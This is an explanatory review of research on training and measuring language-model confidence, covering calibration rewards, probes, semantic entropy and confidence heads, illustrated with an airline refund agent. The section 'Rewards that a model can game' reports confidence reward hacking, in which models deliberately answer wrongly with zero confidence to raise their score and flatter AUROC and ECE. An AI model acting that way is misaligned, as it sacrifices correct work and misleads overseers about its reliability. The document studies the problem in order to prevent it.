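Pres and colleagues treat a model's stated confidence as another description it gives of itself. Training can compare that confidence with how often the model answers the question correctly over repeated attempts, but this requires correct answers from outside the model.

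## Can a model be trained to give lower confidence to its wrong answers?

Training can lower a model's confidence in its wrong answers, but it works better on the kinds of questions the model trained on than on unfamiliar ones. Developers do this by rewarding accurate confidence as well as correct answers. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, nearly always improves, partly because the model learns how often it is right on average. Discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, improves less and sometimes not at all.

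### Why a reward for correctness encourages guessing

Plain RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an average reward of p, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right does better on average than abstaining. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from Kalai and colleagues that this incentive to guess leads to high rates of hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact).

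Because the reward also ignores stated confidence, nothing in it teaches an airline agent to doubt a wrong denial.

The effect on discrimination varies. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell, as described earlier, and the AUROC of confidence based on token probabilities fell from 0.796 to 0.749. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that rewarding correctness lowered the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on mathematics from 0.58 to 0.45 but raised Qwen3-8B's from 0.51 to 0.66.

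### Paying for abstention

Kalai and colleagues propose a different scoring rule, which Tan and colleagues set out. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold the developer chooses. The expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstain otherwise.

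Suppose the airline wants its agent to decide a request only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. The penalty for a wrong decision is then 0.75/0.25, or 3. A decision with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the agent should hand the request to an employee. At 90%, the expected reward is 0.6, so it should decide.

The rule only indirectly rewards an agent for telling its good decisions from its bad ones. An agent that is right 60% of the time and can't tell them apart would do best by abstaining every time. The developer also has to fix the threshold in advance, although wrong decisions and abstentions may have different consequences for another operator.

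A stated confidence avoids the second problem, because each operator can choose a cut-off later. Tan and colleagues, building on work by Wu and colleagues, derive rewards for confidence by combining the abstention rule over all thresholds. Stating a confidence c amounts to promising to answer at every threshold below c and to abstain at every threshold above it. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the model earns

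right: ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

wrong: −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), a right answer with stated confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The best-known method for training stated confidence uses this reward.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues introduced this method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence c. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

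z − (c − z)²

This is the ordinary correctness reward minus the squared error of the confidence. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected squared error is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the earlier derivation of the Brier score. The expected reward is therefore

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer it considers most likely to be right.

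Suppose the airline agent gives approval a 60% chance of being correct and denial a 40% chance. If it states those confidences honestly, approving scores 0.36 on average and denying scores 0.16. Approving with a stated confidence of 95% scores only 0.24 on average.

In theory, RLCR should also favour repeated success more strongly than plain RLVR does. If an agent's confidence depends only on the request and matches its success rate p, its expected reward is p², which equals pass^2, the chance of succeeding twice in a row. GRPO largely cancels this effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If every rollout for a question states the same confidence, the resulting scores are exactly those of plain RLVR.

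### Rewards that a model can game

A model rewarded only for the accuracy of its confidence, and not for correct answers, can learn to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose the reward were only −(c − z)², where c is the model's confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would earn −0.24 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, the highest possible score. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

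Adding a reward for correctness prevents reward hacking only if the confidence penalty isn't too large. If a developer multiplies the squared error in the model's confidence by k, the expected reward for an honest answer with probability p of being right is (1 − k)p + kp². With k = 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.08 on average, less than the 0 the model would get for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. Tan and colleagues show that k must not exceed 1 to prevent this.

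Other penalties can fail in the same way. The logarithmic score, a common choice, gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Even with 1 point added for each right answer, a model would score higher by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of success was below about 65%.

Damani and colleagues tried some rewards that allow hacking but found no clear evidence of it. Tan and colleagues later found hacking when they trained models on practical sets of questions. The models hacked selectively, failing on only some questions. Rewards that met Tan and colleagues' conditions resisted hacking.

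Hacking can make an agent seem better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the agent deliberately fails its hardest requests and reports a confidence of 0 on them, both its AUROC and its ECE improve. Only its accuracy gets worse, so a tester should report accuracy alongside both measures.

Safe rewards can still encourage caution or boldness. RLCR penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally. If the true chance is 60%, stating either 80% or 40% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Giving every abstention threshold equal weight produces a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. With the same 60% chance, stating 80% now lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. Tan and colleagues found that models tended to develop the bias their reward encouraged. An airline might prefer this more cautious reward if wrong refunds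 are expensive, but if the reward lowers all the confidence scores without changing their order, it won't help the airline find the wrong decisions.

### Results with RLCR

The table shows results on mathematics questions, and all the figures are based on the models' stated confidence. Lee and Lee tested the first three models, and Ma and colleagues tested the fourth.

| | ECE before training | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR | AUROC before training | AUROC, correctness reward | AUROC, RLCR |
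|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B (Ma and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

RLCR cut ECE by more than half in all four cases. It also raised AUROC substantially in three of them, but Qwen2.5-7B was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones after training than before.

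The gains in discrimination mostly disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. When Lee and Lee tested their three models on factual questions and other kinds of reasoning, RLCR's AUROC was 0.54, 0.66 and 0.64, compared with 0.53, 0.65 and 0.61 before training. ECE still fell considerably, for example from 0.49 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B, so an operator who looked only at ECE would think the training had carried over well.

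RLCR may also reduce accuracy. The Llama model reached 59.5% on mathematics with a correctness reward but 52.1% with RLCR, while Qwen3-8B lost less than one percentage point. Ma and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7% on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems.

### Separate signals for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues blame this loss on a conflict between the two goals. Suppose the airline agent states 95% confidence on its correct approvals and 90% on its wrong denials, and is right 60% of the time, so its average confidence is far too high. Training can lower that average by teaching the agent to state smaller numbers. It can also do so by making the wrong denials more common, since they come with lower confidence, but this makes the agent less accurate. Ma and colleagues prove that the two goals conflict whenever a model is overconfident and its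 confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO) applies a correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a separate confidence reward only to the tokens of the stated confidence. The confidence reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the share of rollouts that got the question right and the individual rollout's own result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With equal weights and a 60% success rate, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one.

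On five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, DCPO had an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.782 for RLCR. On three programming benchmarks its AUROC was only 0.007 to 0.016 higher than RLCR's, so its main advantage there was accuracy.

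An independent comparison, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, did not find the same advantage. It trained Qwen3-8B with both methods and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks. RLCR had the higher AUROC (0.82 against 0.78) and slightly higher accuracy (65.3% against 64.7%). RLCR also showed no loss of accuracy compared with plain RLVR. The two studies used different training software and prompts, so their results may conflict because of details that neither study isolated.

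DCPO's confidence reward can encourage overconfidence when the agent can't tell which of its attempts succeeded. Suppose 60% of the attempts are right, and the target confidence is 0.8 for those and 0.3 for the rest. Always stating 0.8 gives an average absolute error of 0.20, while always stating 0.6, the true success rate, gives 0.24. With squared error, 0.6 would be the best choice. Tan and colleagues make the general point that this kind of reward doesn't necessarily encourage calibrated confidence.

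### Confidence in the reasoning

In Lee and Lee's method, also called RL-ARC, the model states two numbers, its confidence a in the answer and its confidence r in the reasoning that led to it. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty proportional to (a − r)² if the answer is right, or to r² if it is wrong. The aim is to make the model state high confidence only when it is confident in both its answer and its reasoning.

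RL-ARC improved calibration more consistently than discrimination:

| | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, RL-ARC | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tasks | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, other tasks | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
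| Llama-8B, other tasks | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The extra penalty may explain this pattern, because it encourages the model to understate its confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating about 48%. Smaller weights bring that figure closer to 60%. On unfamiliar tasks, where models are usually overconfident, this bias would lower ECE without changing how the answers rank by confidence.

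RL-ARC also preserved more accuracy than RLCR, most clearly on the Llama model (56.7% against 52.1% on mathematics). But a simpler method was as good or better at telling right answers from wrong ones on familiar questions. Lee and Lee trained a separate program to predict whether an ordinary RLVR model's answers were right. Its AUROC on mathematics was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. On other tasks its AUROC was only 0.51 and 0.57, so an operator should test such a predictor on the work it will judge.

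### Too few confidence values

A model can learn only from the confidence values it produces during training, and most models produce very few different values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten answers per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 0.5, and even the confidences for wrong answers clustered at a few high values.

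Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this overconfidence because the push towards a value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose the airline agent has a 30% chance of deciding a request correctly, but states 95% in 98 of 100 attempts and 30% in the other two. In eight attempts, there is only a 15% chance that it states 30% at least once. The expected push towards 30% is about one-thirteenth as strong as it would be if the agent stated the two values equally often.

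The model can still reduce its average penalty by switching between the confidence levels it usually gives, for example from 95% to 90% on every question. This improves ECE but doesn't make right and wrong answers any easier to tell apart. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

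The researchers tracked three methods during training: RLCR, DCPO and CoCA, in which the model gives its confidence before its answer. ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

However, all three methods had a higher AUROC than the original model on the final mathematics benchmarks. The difference may arise because training with these methods kept only questions that had both right and wrong rollouts. If the AUROC during training was calculated from those rollouts, it would depend little on recognising which questions are easy or hard, whereas that ability does raise AUROC on the final benchmarks. The fall during training is therefore a reason for concern about how well the models tell right attempts at the same question from wrong ones, but it doesn't show that confidence training makes discrimination worse overall.

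The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It has four steps:

- The model answers each training question 50 times, and a check marks every answer right or wrong.
- Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (1 or 0).
- The researchers select the same number of examples for each target value, since otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
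- The model learns the confidence from all the selected answers but the reasoning only from the right ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

For a refund request that the agent gets right 60% of the time, the targets are 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, each halfway between the individual result (1 or 0) and the success rate, as in DCPO. Averaged over all the agent's answers to that request, the targets equal 0.6, so they don't distort its overall confidence. Halfway is the furthest the targets can move towards the success rate while guaranteeing that no wrong answer gets a higher target than a right one, even when the wrong answer is to an easier question. In a comparison of five mixtures after fine-tuning alone, the halfway target gave the highest AUROC on mathematics, 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the individual result alone and 0.73 for the success rate alone.

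The table shows AUROC for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, with and without CalibSFT. ReDoubt trains confidence after a separate round of RLVR, and C3RL uses whole-number confidences from 0 to 9.

| | Mathematics | Mathematics, CalibSFT first | Other tasks | Other tasks, CalibSFT first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
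| ReDoubt | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

CalibSFT improved AUROC for all five methods on both groups of tasks, and average accuracy rose slightly. Repeating the RLCR and DCPO experiments with three random seeds gave similar results. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning was less useful because it lowered AUROC on the other tasks from 0.66 to 0.61, although it cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25.

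These results support the explanation but don't prove it. CalibSFT widens the range of confidences the model uses, but it also gives the model thousands of extra examples of which of its answers were right, and those examples could help on their own. Using more confidence values also doesn't guarantee better discrimination. After fine-tuning alone, a version without the balanced selection had a slightly higher AUROC than the balanced one (0.82 against 0.80), although it gave most of its answers a confidence of 0 or 1.

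The scale on which a model states its confidence also matters. When the researchers let an RLCR model state only low, medium or high confidence, its AUROC on mathematics was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when it could state its confidence in hundredths. Asking for a number is therefore better for an operator who wants to rank answers.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a stronger case for supervised fine-tuning. It compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data, which covered seven tasks and included exercises in judging its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average AUROC of 0.879 and an ECE of 0.034. GRPO improved accuracy but left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.809. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, lowered AUROC to 0.785. The training data covered all seven test tasks, so these results don't show whether the benefit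 would carry over to unfamiliar tasks, on which CalibSFT's fine-tuning stage did badly.

### Agents that predict failure

An agent needs to know whether a task is going wrong before the task ends. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to state, at each step, its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Each step is labeled with the outcome of the whole attempt, so even a sensible step counts as a failure if the attempt fails.

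The main experiment used ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent carries out household tasks through text commands. Hathidara compared four confidence rewards based on the Brier score with a control that rewarded only the correct format. The last row shows, for comparison, an agent that always states the average success rate over all steps.

| | AUROC, first three steps | ECE, all steps | Brier score, all steps | Success in the most confident 10% of early steps |
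|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.689 | 0.419 | 0.250 | 49% |
| Format reward only | 0.708 | 0.429 | 0.253 | 47% |
| Four confidence rewards | 0.737 to 0.790 | 0.053 to 0.115 | 0.044 to 0.054 | 56% to 66% |
| Always 5.7% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.054 | 20% |

The confidence rewards raised early AUROC by 0.048 to 0.101, compared with 0.019 for the control. Task success hardly changed, at 19% to 20%. Most of the apparently much larger improvement in calibration came from the agents learning how rarely they succeed. Their average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts usually run longer. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would match the worst of the trained agents' Brier scores without telling successful attempts from failed ones.

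The length of an attempt can also inflate AUROC. An attempt that has already taken many steps is more likely to fail, so confidence that falls with every step will look informative. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, training raised AUROC over all steps from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld. A predictor that used only step number and output length scored 0.787. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained agent still scored 0.626, compared with 0.534 before training. The first three steps are a fairer test because step number alone predicts almost nothing there.

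Hathidara also checked whether the agent could tell successful from failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, training did not detectably improve this. In the first three steps, AUROC within tasks was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards. Among tasks that had mixed results both before and after training, AUROC was slightly lower after training with every confidence reward. There were only 7 to 13 such tasks for each reward, so the test could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss.

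The gain in ALFWorld came from recognising earlier which tasks the agent would fail. At the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, AUROC across tasks rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Training gives the agent many examples to learn this from. If all six attempts at a task fail, the attempts with lower confidence get a higher reward, so the agent learns to be less confident about that task at every step. It can learn to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task only when some succeed and others fail.

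The result was more encouraging in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where AUROC within tasks rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but did not rise over whole attempts. The ALFWorld experiments used only one training run for each of the four confidence rewards, so small differences between them are weak evidence that one reward works better than another.

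This kind of training could help the airline's agent send difficult requests to staff early. There is less evidence that it would help when the agent approves the same request on three attempts and denies it on two.

### Rewarding the ranking directly

If discrimination is the goal, a developer could reward a model for giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, rather than for stating accurate probabilities. Hathidara tested such a reward on recorded attempts in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. It approximates AUROC by giving a successful attempt more reward when its confidence is above the running average for failed attempts, and a failed attempt more reward when its confidence is below the running average for successful ones.

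The ranking reward reached an AUROC of 0.845, about the same as the Brier reward's 0.864. All six confidence rewards in the comparison scored between 0.820 and 0.882, with overlapping margins of error, while training on the task reward alone gave 0.559. These figures cover all steps, so the effect of attempt length raises them.

The Brier reward's equal performance was to be expected, because it already rewards discrimination. When a model that is right 60% of the time learns to state 60% instead of 95%, its Brier score improves by about 0.12, as in the earlier example. If it also learned to separate its right answers perfectly from its wrong ones, the score would improve by another 0.24. The second gain is larger but harder to achieve, because the model needs information about which answers are wrong.

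The training algorithm mattered more than the form of the reward. With a reward that combined ranking with a small bonus for keeping confidence away from 0 and 1, GRPO reached AUROCs of 0.613 and 0.676 in two runs. A variant that compares each rollout with the average of the others reached 0.801 and 0.876.

A ranking reward also doesn't encourage a model to state accurate probabilities. Tan and colleagues point out this problem in a method by Luo and colleagues that directly rewards a better trade-off between errors and the share of questions answered. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains confidence before and after reasoning, warns that improving only one of ECE and AUROC can make the other worse. Its 7-billion-parameter model had the lowest ECE on all four benchmarks but the best or equal-best AUROC on only two.

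Developers can instead train for discrimination first and correct the calibration afterwards. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tested this in recursive self-training, where a model learns repeatedly from its own outputs. It used focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right with high confidence. The resulting model was poorly calibrated, but adjusting its temperature, without using any labelled answers, lowered its calibration error (ECE) from 0.147 to 0.094, close to the 0.090 of standard training. After the adjustment, its AUROC, which measures discrimination, was 0.750, versus 0.699 for standard training.

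## Do a model's internal signals identify its errors better than its stated confidence?

On factual questions, a model's internal signals usually identify its errors better than its stated confidence does. The best results come from probes, small classifiers trained to predict whether a model's answer is correct based on its hidden state (the list of activations it computes for one token at one layer). But probes mainly recognise which questions a model can answer. They are much weaker at separating right from wrong answers to the same question, and so far they are little help in predicting early which of an agent's attempts at a task will fail.

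### Four signals

Stated confidence takes only a few extra tokens, and any user can ask for it.

Token probability is usually the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens of its answer:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the nth root of the product of an answer's n token probabilities keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they contain more tokens. If the airline agent gives the two tokens of "refund approved" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.6. Computing the score costs nothing extra if the provider reveals the probabilities.

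Semantic entropy, from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues, measures agreement among several sampled answers. Software first groups the answers by meaning, so that "refund approved" and "we will return your money" count as one. It then calculates

−Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) follows this method with five answers per question, and puts two answers in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead groups answers whose numerical summaries are similar enough. Three approvals and two denials give an entropy of 0.67, and five matching answers give 0. The operator pays for five or more complete answers instead of one.

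Semantic entropy gives one score to the whole question, so it can flag a refund request as doubtful but can't distinguish the approvals from the denials. The share of matching answers, described earlier, would score each approval 0.6 and each denial 0.4.

A probe is usually a logistic regression:

confidence = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one learned weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe takes thousands of answers labeled right or wrong. Once trained, it adds almost no computation per answer, but using it requires access to the model's hidden states.

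### How well each signal ranks answers

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared three of these signals on the same questions, using five open models and three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The models answered each question 20 times. Yeh and colleagues measured confidence by having three language models rate how sure the wording of an answer sounded, and agreement as the share of answers in the largest group.

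Two other studies include probes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models that wrote out their confidence as a number from 1 to 100. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, almost entirely on SQuAD. The table gives AUROC for different models and questions in each row, so only figures within a row are comparable.

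| | Stated or expressed confidence | Token probability | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, MMLU | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.65 | – |
| Five models, SQuAD 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | – |
| Five models, TruthfulQA | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 | – |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.64 | – | 0.95 |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.67 | 0.57 | – | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2, mostly SQuAD | near 0.5 | 0.80 | – | 0.88 |

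Yeh and colleagues found that token probability and agreement both identified errors better than the confidence expressed in the models' wording, though only barely on TruthfulQA. The wording may have been at a disadvantage because the prompt didn't ask the models to convey doubt. When the prompt did ask for this, the wording's AUROC was 0.57, 0.52 and 0.63, still lower than agreement's in every case. Their token probability measure also took more computation than usual, since they averaged it over all the answers in the largest group.

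Xi and colleagues found the opposite, with stated confidence doing much better than token probability. Their models reason at length before answering, which, as noted earlier, can push the probability of the final answer close to 1. Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time on TriviaQA, and the ECE of its token probabilities was 0.25. If the probabilities were too high throughout, they averaged about 0.98 (0.73 + 0.25), which leaves little room to rank answers by them.

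The result also depends on which tokens are included. Alves and Vermeersch got 0.80 by averaging over the short answer alone, but 0.64 when they also included the explanation and formatting around it.

Probes did best in every comparison in the table that included one, but not in every comparison outside it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared how well a probe and the entropy of the first token's probabilities predicted whether a model would get a question right at least once in six tries. The probe's AUROC was 0.15 higher for a Llama model and 0.11 higher for a Gemma model, but the two signals tied at 0.88 for a Qwen model. On programming problems, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found that a probe scored about the same as token entropy for one model (0.842 against 0.838) and slightly lower than token probability for another (0.677 against 0.703).

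Some of what a probe detects is also visible in the text. A probe on a four-billion-parameter model reached 0.81 in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), while a classifier using only text features reached 0.78. A company without access to hidden states may therefore lose less than the table suggests. Alves and Vermeersch's text-only classifiers reached 0.80, as good as token probability.

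### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Most of a probe's high AUROC comes from detecting hard questions. Xi and colleagues also calculated AUROC by comparing only answers to the same question. For Qwen3-14B, the probe scored 0.65, the share of samples giving the same answer scored 0.64, and stated confidence scored 0.60. For Ministral, the share of samples giving the same answer scored highest at 0.67, and the probe scored 0.64.

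For the five refund attempts, a probe would be a slightly better guide than the agent's stated confidence. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote.

### Errors that repeat

Comparing samples catches arbitrary errors but, as noted earlier, misses those the model reliably repeats, a distinction that *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) also draws.

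In a 2025 experiment reported in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), Tan and colleagues drew fifteen samples per question and called an error self-consistent if every sample gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for self-consistent errors and 0.88 for other errors. The below-chance score is to be expected, because entropy is 0, its lowest possible value, when all the samples agree. A self-consistent error can therefore have the same entropy as a correct answer, but never a higher one. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes the same result as a collapse of consistency-based detection.

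Such errors can be common on hard questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* cites Ding's finding that even when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

This suggests that training a model to repeat itself could make its errors harder to detect by comparing samples. If a tenth of a model's errors are self-consistent, combining Tan and colleagues' two figures gives an overall AUROC of about 0.84. If consistency training raised that share to eight tenths, the AUROC would fall to about 0.54, and comparing samples would hardly help find errors. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured detection before and after consistency training. It assumes that both figures used the same correct answers and that training leaves the signal for the remaining errors unchanged. *Reasoning Concentrates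 Errors* comes closest to testing this. It found that reasoning makes errors more consistent, but it kept the model's weights fixed.

A probe can do better here because it doesn't depend on disagreement. On TruthfulQA, where models repeat popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Xi and colleagues are less encouraging. They asked Qwen3-14B each MMLU question with the options in four different orders and grouped the questions by how its majority answer behaved:

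| | Same right answer in every order | Answer changes with the order | Same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 42% | 4% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Average probe score | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe does not detect confident misconceptions. On average, it scores them lower than the stable right answers, a distinction that agreement across the four orders could not make. But it scores them higher than the answers that change with the order, even though those are right nearly ten times as often. An operator who sent the lowest-scoring answers to staff would mostly send the answers that change with the order before the misconceptions.

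### Confidence heads

A developer can build a probe into the model as a confidence head, an extra output that produces a score alongside the text. Alves and Vermeersch's head has 2,305 parameters, one for each of the 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2's final hidden state plus a constant. They trained only the head, so the model's answers didn't change.

The head gave a wide range of scores, while the model's stated confidence took only 8 distinct values over 10,705 answers, which leaves an operator few cut-offs to choose from. With a cut-off of 0.5, the head passed 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it passed were right. The model's stated confidence passed nearly all answers, and 82% of those were right.

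The head was, however, less well calibrated than stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.22 against 0.07. Its Brier score of 0.16 was no better than always stating the model's average accuracy. In Murphy's decomposition of that score, the head had the highest resolution of any method tested (0.064, against 0.012 for stated confidence), but an equally large calibration error cancelled it out. Rescaling could remove most of that error and lower the head's Brier score to about 0.09, but no rescaling could bring the score for stated confidence that low.

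Another head, by Shelmanov and colleagues, scores every factual claim in a response using different signals, namely attention maps (records of which earlier tokens the model drew on) and token probabilities. It needs no repeated sampling, but it does need training data with the false claims labeled. *Gaokerena* (2026) adapts this head for Persian medical models.

*Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) adds an extra output head that trains on ordinary text, without marked answers. A standard output layer makes all the token probabilities add up to 1, so if "approved" and "granted" are equally good, neither can get more than 0.5. The extra head scores each token separately and can give both a high value. According to the paper, it holds up better on unfamiliar material than methods that learn from quality ratings. However, it measures whether the wording is plausible,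 so it can give a high score to a refund denial based on a misread policy.

*TrAC* (2026) combines a head with a form of sampling that requires only a few extra tokens instead of several full attempts. After the model has answered, the software reuses its reasoning to generate the final answer a second time. The head then receives three inputs: whether the answers match, how probable the new tokens were, and a profile of the original reasoning. Since both answers follow the same reasoning, a mistake in that reasoning will probably appear in both.

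### Teaching a model to state what its hidden states imply

Customers who use a model through a text-only service can't attach a probe to it. Xi and colleagues therefore used a probe to create training data, so that the finished model would state its confidence more accurately without one.

Xi and colleagues first trained the probe on Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. It reads the hidden state between the reasoning and the final answer, at a layer 60% of the way through the model. The model then answered each training question 20 times, and the probe scored every response. Software replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end and wherever the reasoning gave a confidence number. A second language model rejected responses whose tone no longer fitted the new score, such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. Xi and colleagues then fine-tuned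 the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

The procedure does not correct wrong answers. For example, one response named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The correct answer was Glasgow. In the training data, the answer is still York, but the confidence is 66%.

The table shows results on TriviaQA and average results on three sets of factual questions not used in training. The first row is the original model, and the last is the probe that reads that model's hidden states.

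| | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | Other sets ECE | Other sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Fine-tuned, confidence left as it was | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuned on the question's success rate | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Fine-tuned on the question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
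| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.056 | 0.814 |

The model fine-tuned on probe scores gained most of the probe's advantage, even on the other sets, where it closed about 88% of the gap in ECE and 69% of the gap in AUROC. Accuracy rose by about two points, but it also rose when the confidence was left unchanged, so the probe scores weren't responsible. Ministral improved similarly, with its AUROC on the other sets rising from 0.64 to 0.78.

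Calibration was still poor on some unfamiliar questions. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the version trained on average probe scores was right only 7.7% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.101, worse than the 0.071 it would have received by always stating 7.7% confidence.

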